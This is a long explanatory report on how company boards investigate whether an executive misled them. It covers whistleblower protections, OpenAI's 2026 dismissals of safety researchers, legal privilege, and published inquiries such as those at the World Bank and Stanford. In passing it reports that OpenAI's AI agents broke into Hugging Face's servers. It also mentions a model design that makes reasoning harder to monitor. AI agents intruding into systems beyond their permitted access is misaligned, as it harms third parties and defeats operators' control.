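| California section 1102.5 | Employees who report a violation of law | Probably not |
| California SB 53 | Covered employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act's AI rules | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Mainly employees of public companies who report fraud | No at most private companies; doubtful at public ones |
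| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone telling the SEC about a possible securities violation | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers and others who report breaches of listed EU laws | Generally no, but national law may add protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Employees and contractors who report illegality, security weaknesses or serious danger | No |

There is a reasonable case for leaving this gap in the statutes. If the law protected every accusation that a boss misled someone, an employee who expected to be fired could make one to gain protection, and courts would have to settle many workplace disputes. A board's own rule can be narrower, protecting the honest answers that directors need from witnesses in a particular committee's inquiry.

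### Exit agreements and stock

Private AI companies often give employees much of their pay in stock that employees can sell only when the company allows it. This gives the company power over them even after they leave.

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, write that he put at risk nearly $2 million of vested stock, which he had already earned. A non-disparagement clause can forbid true statements, so a former employee who signed one might hesitate to tell even a board committee that the chief executive had misled directors.

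After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' stock or keep them from selling it. The signature shows he approved the papers, but a chief executive may sign long documents without reading every clause. An investigator would need to ask who explained the papers to him and whether anyone later raised the clause with him.

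OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested stock, removed the clause, and released them from any non-disparagement promise that wasn't mutual. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. In July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

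These changes removed the most direct threat, but employees may still worry that the company could retaliate without canceling anything, for example by excluding them from the next share sale or refusing to give them a reference.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information published an article about a design in OpenAI's new Astra model that makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI looked for a leak, and its security team called three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarized reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The company suspected them of passing model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher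 then at the safety organization Redwood Research, and reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with him.

OpenAI dismissed all three around October 1. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

On October 8 the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three OpenAI bodies responsible for safety: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of the article and pointed out that it had undermined their own work on keeping models monitorable. They also denied that their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs.

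Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

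CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that OpenAI replied the next day, saying it had acted after "a thorough investigation". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

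An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its model designs, and perhaps to keep its evidence private. But a policy that forbids "mishandling" information is hard to judge without knowing what the researchers shared and who approved it. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident, so it authorized some sharing with both organizations.

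The law probably doesn't do much to protect the researchers OpenAI dismissed. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, withheld judgment on the dismissals but noted that California law protects reports to the government or within the company, not to private outside groups. He added that it probably shouldn't protect reports to outside groups. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as evidence that companies can't police themselves. That goes too far if OpenAI's account is true, since a company can welcome outside evaluators and still punish an employee who gives them material they weren't supposed to have.

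On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would promise not to fire people who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers also raised earlier warnings from two employees, who had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar hadn't mentioned the warnings.

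A director might reasonably ask whether anyone had told the board about those warnings. Korbak and Balesni would be obvious people to interview about the incident, since both had helped investigate it. Balesni also says he coordinated with board members and senior executives on commitments to keep models monitorable, so he may know what the directors heard about those commitments. None of the three is known to have accused an executive of misleading the board, and nobody has reported that a candor inquiry was open. But management can dismiss a potential witness before the board realizes it needs to interview that person.

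The letter also describes a rumor inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". The researchers wrote that nobody had raised the rumor with them, so they had no chance to answer what they believe is a mistaken assumption. If OpenAI relied on that allegation, it made much the same mistake that WilmerHale found in the old board's treatment of Altman.

An earlier dismissal is more relevant to employees who inform a board. OpenAI fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed. In an interview that June with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he had sent some directors a memo criticizing the company's security, that human resources had given him a warning for doing so, and that the company cited the memo when it fired him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Both sides might sincerely believe their accounts, because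 a manager already annoyed with an employee may judge a real policy violation more harshly than they otherwise would.

### What a board can do

During an inquiry, a board should have the committee approve any dismissal, demotion or cut in pay or stock, because management may be unable or unwilling to recognize retaliation in its own decisions. The committee can review these decisions for a group larger than the witnesses, such as all senior managers and everyone in safety, security, finance and legal roles, so that the need for approval doesn't show managers who is a witness. This also avoids giving human resources a list of witnesses, which would reveal who they are.

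If someone is stealing files, security staff should be able to cut off that person's access immediately, without waiting for a meeting, provided that the person's pay continues and they tell the committee within a day. The committee also needs to control searches of personal phones, because they could expose messages sent to the committee's lawyers.

The committee can borrow SB 53's rule on proof and require clear and convincing evidence that the company would have taken the same action if the employee had never spoken up. It should ask managers:

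- Who first proposed the dismissal, on what date, and what did they know about the employee's complaints?
- Which written policy did the employee violate, and did it apply at the time?
- What did the company do to others who broke the same rule?
- Has the employee seen every allegation in writing and had time to answer it?

If the evidence is good, the dismissal can go ahead, because talking to a committee shouldn't give anyone immunity for leaking designs. The company could then truthfully say that independent directors had reviewed the case, without publishing confidential details. Employees would have more reason to believe this than a statement from the managers who made the decision.

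The board should issue a written no-retaliation order on the first day of the inquiry and have the executive under investigation sign it. The order should cover jobs, pay, references, visa sponsorship and access to share sales. It should protect witnesses who make honest mistakes, but not those who deliberately lie.

The company should give current and former staff and directors a written release from any confidentiality or non-disparagement terms that would stop them from talking to the committee, a government agency or their own lawyer. In the release, the company should also promise that they won't lose stock for cooperating. To protect trade secrets, the release can require witnesses to give technical documents only to the committee's lawyers, without limiting the witnesses' right to contact regulators.

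The company should pay for witnesses' lawyers from a fund that the committee controls, and let witnesses choose their own. The finance department needs to see only the total. Payment must not depend on what the witness says.

Retaliation may come long after the interviews, when a disappointing performance review attracts less attention. An independent director should check on witnesses every six months for two years and compare their pay, ratings, promotions and stock grants with those of similar colleagues. Because a later board could cancel these checks, the company should also put its promises in a short contract with each witness, who could then enforce them in court even if the executive under investigation was running the company again.

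## Legal privilege and the choice between written and oral findings

After the interviews, the committee's lawyers must report their findings to the committee, either in writing or orally. WilmerHale apparently reported orally at OpenAI. Lawyers who prefer oral reports usually worry that an opponent in a later lawsuit will obtain a written one.

The size of that risk depends on attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine, which protects documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Opponents can sometimes get work product by showing that they have a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent, but judges give more protection to lawyers' own thoughts.

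### What privilege covers

In January 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug maker Upjohn had made payments to government officials. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed 86 people. The tax authorities then demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court held that privilege covered only the lawyers' communications with senior people who could act on their advice.

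In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to limit privilege to employees who help decide how a company acts on legal advice, because junior and middle-level employees often have the facts a lawyer needs. In the hypothetical case of the untested model, privilege would therefore cover what the head of safety tells the committee's lawyers, even though he has no say in what the board does next.

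Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. An opponent can't make the head of safety repeat what he told the lawyers, but can ask him under oath what he wrote to the chief executive on June 10. Upjohn gave the tax authorities a list of the people its lawyers had interviewed, and the authorities questioned about 25 of them. Giving a lawyer a document that already existed doesn't make it privileged. A plaintiff could demand the chief executive's June 11 email to the customer whether or not investigators had found it. Since the best evidence of candor usually predates the inquiry, privilege mostly protects the interviews and the lawyers' analysis.

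The justices gave lawyers' notes of interviews extra protection because they reveal what the lawyer thought important. They required a "far stronger showing" of need than usual to obtain the notes, and did not decide whether any showing could be enough. One purpose of work-product protection is to let lawyers write things down, and the justices quoted an earlier ruling's warning that without it, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten".

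### Inquiries with a business purpose too

A board that investigates its chief executive wants legal advice, but it also wants to know whether to keep her, which is a business question. Two federal appeals courts have ruled on investigations that had both legal and business purposes.

Harry Barko, a former employee of the defense contractor KBR, alleged that the company had inflated costs and accepted kickbacks on military contracts in Iraq. He asked for the files from KBR's internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over, reasoning that regulations and company policy required the investigation, so KBR would have conducted it even if it had not wanted legal advice.

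The D.C. Circuit threw out that order in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). It held that privilege applies if obtaining legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation. Using nonlawyers for many of the interviews did not defeat privilege, because they worked at the direction of KBR's lawyers. The court admitted that privilege can keep critical evidence from a judge or jury, but thought the need for frank conversations with lawyers justified this.

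The FirstEnergy case is closer to one about executive candor. In July 2020, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives with taking part in a bribery scheme, and their complaint implicated FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. Its stock fell 45 percent in a day. Within a week, the company had hired one law firm to investigate, and a committee of independent directors had hired another. That October, FirstEnergy dismissed its chief executive, Charles Jones.

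Shareholders demanded everything from both investigations. The trial judge agreed, partly because the company had used the results for employment and business decisions. The Sixth Circuit reversed him in *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* (2025). The court wrote that what matters is whether a company seeks legal advice, "not what it later does with that advice", and listed firing employees among the ordinary subjects of such advice. A board therefore does not lose privilege merely because it uses its lawyers' findings to decide whether to dismiss a chief executive.

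A candor inquiry may still have a weaker claim to protection than FirstEnergy's investigation did. FirstEnergy had received criminal subpoenas, and its directors and officers soon faced eight lawsuits. A board acting on one manager's complaint may not expect a lawsuit, so a judge might accept privilege but not work-product protection.

The law is also less settled in California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters. In a 2021 case about tax advice, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that privilege depends on the primary purpose of each communication. It left open whether to adopt the D.C. Circuit's more generous wording. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding the question.

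The committee can strengthen its claim to privilege through the engagement letter, the contract that hires the law firm. The letter should name the legal questions, such as whether the executive breached a duty, whether her contract allows dismissal for cause, and whether the company must correct anything it told investors. The directors must actually want these questions answered, because a judge may compare the letter with what the lawyers did.

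A legal hold issued because the board expected litigation also supports the company's claim that the lawyers' notes are work product. The company weakens that claim if it later excuses deleted messages by saying it expected no lawsuit.

### How a company loses the protection

General Cable hired the law firm Morgan Lewis to investigate accounting problems in Latin America. The lawyers described 12 interviews to the SEC aloud, which lawyers call an "oral download", instead of handing over their notes.

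In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled that a law firm had waived work-product protection for its interview notes by summarizing them orally to the SEC. He ordered the firm to disclose the material to its client's former employees whom the SEC was suing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *“Oral Downloads” of Counsel Interviews Waived Attorney Work Product Protection from Disclosure* (2017). *Oral Downloads of Interview Memoranda to Government Regulators Waive Work Product Protection*, by Ceresney, Yannett and colleagues, quotes his view that there was "little to no substantive distinction" between handing over notes and summarizing them orally.

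The National Law Review reported that Morgan Lewis asked the magistrate judge to release mainly the notes its lawyers had taken at the SEC meeting. The parties then settled that part of the dispute, which made an appeal unlikely, according to JD Supra. The judge's order doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive because a listener can learn as much from a detailed summary as from the notes. A committee that wants to help a regulator can supply documents and the names of witnesses, as Upjohn did.

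The same judge held that General Cable had not waived protection by giving similar access to its auditor, Deloitte. Work-product protection generally survives unless the company discloses the material to an adversary, and he did not consider Deloitte an adversary. The Sixth Circuit reached the same conclusion about FirstEnergy, which had given its auditor thousands of documents.

Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose than work-product protection because it depends on confidentiality. At Broadcom, the finance chief's statements were not privileged, because he knew they would go to the auditors. The committee should therefore give auditors the facts they need for the accounts, but not the interview memos.

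Sharing findings with investors is riskier still. A company that reads its lawyers' findings to a nervous investor to save a share sale would probably waive attorney-client privilege over them, and if the investor might sue over the purchase, the company could lose work-product protection too. A board observer, such as the one Microsoft gained at OpenAI after Altman's return, is not a director and should normally leave the room when the lawyers report.

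Baylor University received its findings orally but still lost its protection in stages. It hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton in 2015 to examine its handling of sexual assault allegations, some against football players. According to the legal blog Presnell on Privileges (2017), the firm briefed the governing board without a written report. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that Baylor then published a list of recommendations and 13 pages of findings, dismissed its football coach and reassigned its president.

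Former students sued Baylor, and in 2017 the court held that publishing the findings had waived the university's attorney-client privilege over what it told its lawyers for the investigation. The judge let Baylor withhold the lawyers' own memos and notes as work product, but warned that this might change if it used the investigation as a defense. The plaintiffs later argued that it had done so, which Baylor denied. In June 2020 the court also ordered Baylor to produce the lawyers' work product, as Presnell on Privileges' *Major Decision* (2020) recounts.

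A party can't rely on an investigation to defend itself while hiding the evidence behind it. Mentioning the investigation in passing usually doesn't waive privilege. According to the law firm Cadwalader (2015), the D.C. Circuit's second KBR ruling made it much harder to argue that any reference to an investigation in litigation waives privilege. FirstEnergy also kept its protection after revealing some of its investigation's bare conclusions in an agreement with prosecutors.

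Baylor published far more than bare conclusions, which probably explains much of the difference, though courts in some jurisdictions also apply the rule more strictly than others. A board can probably announce that its lawyers found no deliberate deception without having to hand over the lawyers' notes, but it takes a larger risk if it describes what witnesses said.

Suppose the board dismisses the chief executive for cause and she sues for her severance. If the company answers that an independent investigation found cause, it should expect to hand over the investigators' files. It could instead prove its case with the June 11 email and the head of safety's testimony, without citing the investigation.

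### When shareholders can see privileged material

Shareholders can sometimes get privileged documents even if the company hasn't waived privilege. In *Garner v. Wolfinbarger* (1970), shareholders of an Alabama insurance company alleged that it had defrauded them, and they wanted to know what its lawyer had advised. A federal appeals court reasoned that managers run a company for its shareholders, so they shouldn't always be able to use the company's privilege against those shareholders. It allowed shareholders to overcome the privilege by showing good cause. A judge considers how much stock they hold, whether their claim is plausible, how serious the alleged wrong is, whether they can get the information elsewhere, and whether they are asking for identified documents or searching for anything useful. Legal advice the company received about the shareholders' own lawsuit is much harder to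 get.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this exception in *Wal-Mart v. IBEW* (2014). A union pension fund wanted records about alleged bribery at Wal-Mart's Mexican subsidiary. It also wanted records of how executives had handled an internal investigation, because they had allegedly given control of it to the subsidiary's general counsel, who was among the accused. The court upheld an order to produce privileged documents because the fund had a plausible claim and few other ways to learn how the investigation had gone wrong. It stressed that the exception was narrow and difficult to satisfy.

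Shareholders who suspect that a board whitewashed its chief executive could make a similar argument. They would have a better chance if the investigators had ties to her or had ignored obvious witnesses. Choosing oral findings would do little to reduce this risk, because the shareholders would then ask for the lawyers' notes and emails. A careful written report might even help the board show that it had investigated properly.

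### When a board can refuse a director

A chief executive often sits on the board, and Delaware law treats all directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers. If the board takes legal advice about its chief executive while she is a director, she may therefore be entitled to read it.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (2013) concerned Morgans, a hotel company. Jason Kalisman was a Morgans director and a founding member of the company's largest shareholder. The other directors prepared a major financial deal and kept it from him. When he asked, they told him nothing was in the works. He received hundreds of pages on March 29, 2013, and the board approved the deal the next day over his objection. He sued and asked for the lawyers' papers.

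Vice Chancellor Laster recognized three grounds for denying a director access to privileged material. The director may have agreed in advance to limits on access. The board may have openly formed a special committee, with the director's knowledge, which can then consult its own lawyers in confidence. Or the director and the company may have become such clear opponents that the director could no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers.

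At Morgans, Laster allowed the second and third grounds only from March 30, when the other directors openly formed a subcommittee without Kalisman. He thought it unfair to let them benefit from their earlier secrecy. He also ruled that the risk of Kalisman misusing documents was not enough to justify withholding them.

If the committee copies the chief executive's mailbox before telling her about the inquiry, as advised, she may be able to obtain the legal advice it receives during the secret period. The committee can argue that she was already its opponent, but *Kalisman* makes that argument harder if the committee was hiding the dispute from her. The committee should keep the secret period to a day or two, limit written legal advice during that time to how to preserve evidence, and then formally tell her that the committee exists and has its own lawyers.

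The old OpenAI board may have had this problem. Altman and Brockman were directors until November 17, 2023. If the other four took legal advice on the company's behalf in the preceding weeks, Altman and Brockman had a fair argument that they were entitled to see it.

Some investors can get privileged material through a director. Laster noted that a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director who serves as its representative. The law firm McCarter & English describes a later case in which a company could not assert privilege against investment funds over material created while their director served on its board. The firm advises that an exception must typically be in place before anyone creates the document. If one of the chief executive's financial backers has a board seat, the board should decide at the start whether that director will sit on the committee.

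The chief executive can't use the same privilege to keep the company's legal papers from the board. In a 2020 ruling about WeWork, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that management, acting alone, has no authority to withhold the company's privileged information from a director. If the chief executive emailed the company's in-house lawyers about the safety test, the investigators should ask for those emails.

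Laster left open whether a committee can keep its papers from other directors after it finishes. The board should settle this in the resolution that creates the committee. The resolution should let every later director read the findings, except the subject, who would need the committee's agreement. A later board could change that rule, but only by a vote.

### The case for oral findings

A written finding that the chief executive lied helps anyone who sues the company. Even if the finding is privileged, a judge may rule years later, in a case that nobody foresaw, that the company waived the privilege. Directors may also find it easier to keep a conversation confidential than a document, which any recipient can forward.

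Some lawyers also make the weaker argument that witnesses speak more freely when they know there will be no report. The lawyers take notes anyway, and a witness who fears the chief executive has more reason to worry about who will control the company next year than about whether the findings are written or oral. A report can also refer to witnesses by number or leave out who supplied a fact.

Oral findings are faster. Written reports of more than 300 pages, like those at Coinbase and Baker Hughes, can take months, and a company with a suspended chief executive may not be able to wait that long. But a report on five disputed statements might need only twenty pages. The lawyers could also brief the committee as soon as they reach their conclusions and deliver the written report three weeks later.

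### The case for writing them down

An oral briefing leaves no reliable record of why the investigators reached their conclusions, and directors forget, as the members of Carvana's committee did. If two directors later disagree about whether the lawyers said the chief executive "misled" the board or "may have misled" it, nobody can settle the question, and the board has another dispute about what it was told.

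Later directors have the same difficulty. If someone accuses the chief executive of the same conduct three years from now, the board will want to know whether the first investigators examined it. Outsiders who read only a summary can't check its accuracy at all, because nobody can compare it with the full findings.

Writing also exposes gaps in the reasoning. In the invented case, a lawyer could tell the committee that the chief executive "knew about the testing issue", and the members might accept this without question. To write the finding properly, the lawyer has to specify what the chief executive knew, on which date and from which document.

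A special litigation committee that asks a Delaware court to end a suit must file a written record of its investigation and findings, and the shareholder who sued can obtain documents and question the committee's members. The iGov and Sutherland committees wrote bad reports, but other people could find the faults because the reports were in writing.

Oral findings don't prevent disputes over documents. In the Baylor lawsuit, Pepper Hamilton maintained that it had never written a report. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm threatened with sanctions for alleged discovery foot-dragging in Baylor litigation* reported that the judge was skeptical, writing that the firm's emails and billing entries "strongly indicate" that there had been one, because they mentioned drafts of the findings. Lawyers who brief a board after months of work nearly always have outlines, slides and interview memos. An opponent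 who overcomes the privilege will get those drafts and notes, with no final report to correct them.

In a candor inquiry, the case for written findings is stronger than the case for oral ones. Written findings do create litigation risk, but oral findings reduce it only modestly, and the lack of a record harms every later director who has to decide whether to trust the same executive.

### Three middle courses

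A board can keep a record without publishing everything. The table compares three ways to do it.

| Course | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A privileged full report and a separate factual report | The board can share the facts with staff or regulators and keep the legal advice confidential | The company pays for two reports, which must agree; sharing the factual one may waive privilege over the interviews behind it |
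| A written report held by the committee | The full reasoning survives, later directors can check it, and the risk of waiver is low | Outsiders have to trust the committee; shareholders may still obtain the report under *Garner* |
| A public summary approved by the investigators | Outsiders learn the main findings, and the company can't easily distort them | Readers can't test it without a fuller report, and more detail means a greater risk of waiver |

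The factual report would set out, for each disputed statement, what the chief executive said, what was true and what she had been told. The privileged report would also address whether she breached a duty, whether the board has cause to dismiss her and who might sue. Baylor's published findings were a factual report of roughly this kind, so the risk of waiving privilege is serious. The lawyers can reduce it by basing the factual report on existing documents and witnesses' short signed statements, and by leaving out what people said in privileged interviews.

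Investigators who approve a public summary should have the right, in their engagement letter, to object if the company publishes something they consider misleading. Their approval gives the public less assurance than it appears to. Because the company is their client and they owe it confidentiality, they can refuse to approve a bad summary but usually can't tell the public why.

The written report held by the committee is the best default because the board can produce either of the other two from it later, but can't turn an oral briefing into a reliable report once the lawyers have moved on to other work. If a committee chooses oral findings anyway, it should have the lawyers read out a one-sentence conclusion on each disputed statement, with the main evidence for it, and record those sentences word for word in its privileged minutes.

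## Who should receive the findings, and what other institutions published

Once the lawyers deliver their findings, the committee has to decide who can read them. Sending everyone the full findings could expose witnesses and waive the company's legal privilege. But several groups outside the committee have to make decisions based on the findings, and each needs to see enough of them to decide well.

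| Reader | What they need | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The full board, except the subject and conflicted directors | The whole report and access to the evidence | It must decide whether to keep the executive, and may have voted on false information |
| The board of a nonprofit parent | The whole report | It chooses the company's directors and must judge whether the mission suffered |
| The subject | The findings about her and the reasons, before publication | She may want to answer publicly or contest a dismissal |
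| Witnesses | The outcome, and any passage that could identify them | They can correct mistakes and prepare for colleagues' questions |
| Staff | Whether the allegation was true and what will change | They have to work for the executive, or for a successor |
| Investors | The main findings, and corrections of anything false the company told them | They decide whether to hold their shares, and some vote on directors |
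| Auditors | Facts that bear on the accounts, and whether the executive deceived the board | They rely partly on the executive's written assurances |
| Regulators | Facts and documents within their remit, and corrections of earlier statements | They may need to act on a danger or a violation |
| The public | A summary with a finding on each main allegation | They are exposed to the company's products and can't question its directors |

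Boards can easily forget to share the findings with the company's auditors. The chief executive normally signs a letter each year assuring the auditors that management has given them all the relevant information. If they learn that she misled the board, they will have to reconsider how far to trust that letter.

In a hybrid company, the same people may sit on both boards. They should still receive the report separately as the nonprofit's board and record a separate decision, because the nonprofit's board must consider whether the directors it appointed supervised the executive properly, as well as whether the company should keep her.

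The order in which people receive the findings also matters, because if the executive's own team gets them first, it can prepare the staff and the press for its version. The bank Wells Fargo kept even interim findings from its management until two days before publishing them in 2017. A sensible order is the two boards, then the executive, then the witnesses, with staff, investors and the public all hearing on the same day.

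### Three inquiries that ended in a published report

OpenAI published a few paragraphs about its review of Sam Altman's dismissal. Three other institutions published much more about their senior leaders. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written for the World Bank, examined who had altered the Bank's country rankings. Filip (2023) reported to Stanford University's trustees on their president's research. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) examined accounts that its staff had opened without customers' permission.

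| | World Bank | Stanford | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The Bank, for its executive directors | A special committee of trustees | The independent directors |
| Investigators | The law firm WilmerHale | Mark Filip of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, with five outside scientists | Four directors, with the law firm Shearman & Sterling |
| Duration | 8 months, 2021 | 7 months, 2022 to 2023 | 6 months, 2016 to 2017 |
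| Evidence | 5 million documents collected and 80,000 reviewed; more than 36 interviews | More than 50,000 documents; more than 50 meetings with witnesses | 35 million documents searched; 100 interviews |
| Main findings | Leaders put undue pressure on staff to raise China's ranking | The president committed no misconduct but failed to correct errors properly | Sales targets drove the abuses, and managers played them down to the board |
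| Publication | 15 pages | 95 pages | 110 pages |
| Consequence | The Bank ended the rankings; Kristalina Georgieva kept her later job | The president resigned | Five executives dismissed for cause; more than $180 million in pay withheld or taken back |

WilmerHale wrote its World Bank report two years before its review for OpenAI, so OpenAI's short summary probably reflects what the company wanted more than how the law firm works.

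### The World Bank and a witness who became a subject

The World Bank used to rank countries each year by how easy it was to do business in them. In October 2017 the finished draft put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was trying to raise more capital from its member countries, and Chinese officials had been complaining about their ranking. After senior Bank officials intervened, staff changed three pieces of data, and China came out 78th again. Kristalina Georgieva was the Bank's chief executive at the time, under President Jim Yong Kim, and by 2021 she was running the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

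Machen and colleagues laid out the evidence against Georgieva by date. On October 18 she held a meeting, rejected one way of raising China's score and asked a manager to test another. The next day a senior director advised her to publish the real numbers. Someone then told a manager that Georgieva had asked her adviser, Simeon Djankov, to see the report through to publication. Djankov and the managers found the three data points, and on October 20 she emailed the senior director to "wrap this up". A week later she went to a manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report and thanked the manager for helping to "resolve the problem".

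This much detail lets a reader see which findings have strong evidence and which have weak evidence. Djankov said he played no part, but he approved the changes in an email, and building records show he was in Washington when he said he was mostly in London. Georgieva denied asking him to get involved. WilmerHale believed the managers over both of them, but the email and building records show only that Djankov took part, not who asked him to.

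WilmerHale also guessed at Georgieva's motive, writing that she had collected the printed copy "presumably" to check the changes. One of the most quoted lines, that she thanked the senior director for doing his "bit for multilateralism", rests on his account of a private conversation. A few pages later the lawyers quote it as "part for multilateralism". The slip is harmless here, but a similar one could matter in a dispute over an executive's exact words.

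The economist Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the previous year's rankings, used the evidence to build a chronology, *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*. In it, he urged anyone with an opinion about Georgieva to read WilmerHale's report first.

The IMF's executive board had to decide whether Georgieva should keep her current job. It met eight times and held two long discussions with her and two with WilmerHale, according to *Statement By The IMF On Its Review On The Investigation*, as reproduced by Taktakishvili (2021). On October 11, 2021, the board concluded that the information "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and it expressed full confidence in her. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2021) of a call with her says that WilmerHale had raised legitimate concerns, but that without "further direct evidence" there was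 no basis for replacing her.

The word "conclusively" suggests a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities, so the IMF's directors may have accepted much of what WilmerHale found. Because their statement did not address any particular piece of evidence, it is hard to know whether they did, and outsiders cannot test the board's reasoning as they can WilmerHale's.

Georgieva called the accusations "outrageous and untrue" and also objected to how the investigators had treated her. When WilmerHale asked her for an interview in July 2021, a partner wrote in an email, "You are not a subject of our review." Lawder and Shalal (2021), in *IMF chief Georgieva's lawyer claims data probe violated World Bank staff rules*, reported that the email cited the Bank's staff rules. Her lawyer argued that those rules entitled her to know she was a subject and to respond to the findings. But WilmerHale's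 published report covered board officials under a different code, and a separate report on staff misconduct was to follow.

WilmerHale replied that it had followed all applicable rules and had told Georgieva that its report would go to the board and that the Bank could disclose what she said. She also complained that she never got to check the notes of her interview, according to CEPR, a research group that took her side. In late October the Bank's board declined to hear her. Shalal (2021) reported that the board gave as its reason that it had no role in the staff inquiry, whose report would go to the human resources department.

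Her complaint about the email is fair, whichever rules applied. Someone who believes she is only a witness might not bring a lawyer or ask for her old documents. Investigators often can't tell at the start where the evidence will lead, but once they suspect a witness, they can tell her so and interview her again. WilmerHale published her denial that she had involved Djankov, but her lawyer says she had no chance to answer the findings before the Bank released them.

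### Stanford: an investor on the committee and witnesses who held back

In late 2022, critics alleged that research papers co-written by Stanford's president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, contained manipulated images. On December 2, Jerry Yang, the chair of the trustees, appointed a five-member committee, including himself, to investigate. In the same statement, published on the Stanford Board of Trustees' *Special Committee* (2022) page, Yang praised the president's "integrity and honor" and said he was confident they would continue. Trustees shouldn't vouch for someone's integrity before they investigate it.

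Another committee member, Felix Baker, had an $18 million stake in Denali Therapeutics, a biotech company that Tessier-Lavigne co-founded. The Stanford Daily's *Sources refused to participate in Stanford investigation of president* (2023) recounts that Baker stepped away after the student newspaper revealed the stake. On December 7 the trustees listed the other four members on their website without mentioning Baker, so readers of the page would not have learned of the conflict.

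The scientists examined twelve papers. They concluded that Tessier-Lavigne had not manipulated data, had not known that others were doing so, and had not been reckless in missing it. But they also found that other people had apparently manipulated data in at least four of the five papers on which he was a principal author, and that on four occasions between 2001 and 2021 he had "failed to decisively and forthrightly correct mistakes".

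Publishing findings this specific helped him by addressing a fraud claim that a statement of the trustees' confidence alone would not have answered. News reports had claimed that his former employer, Genentech, found fraud in a paper he published in 2009. The panel concluded that the claim appeared to be mistaken, though it criticized the paper's rigor.

Tessier-Lavigne received the report before the public did and responded the day it was released. In *Message to the Stanford community*, he wrote that the report "clearly refutes" the allegations of fraud and misconduct, and that he should have been "more diligent" about corrections in some instances. His description is milder than the panel's, and readers can compare the two because both are public.

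Cohen Seglias' *The Scandal That Shouldn’t Be* argued that Stanford had bypassed the established process for research misconduct, and that much of the press coverage wrongly implied that the university's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, was responsible for fraudulent science. The complaint about the coverage has some force, but a vaguer report probably wouldn't have made it more accurate.

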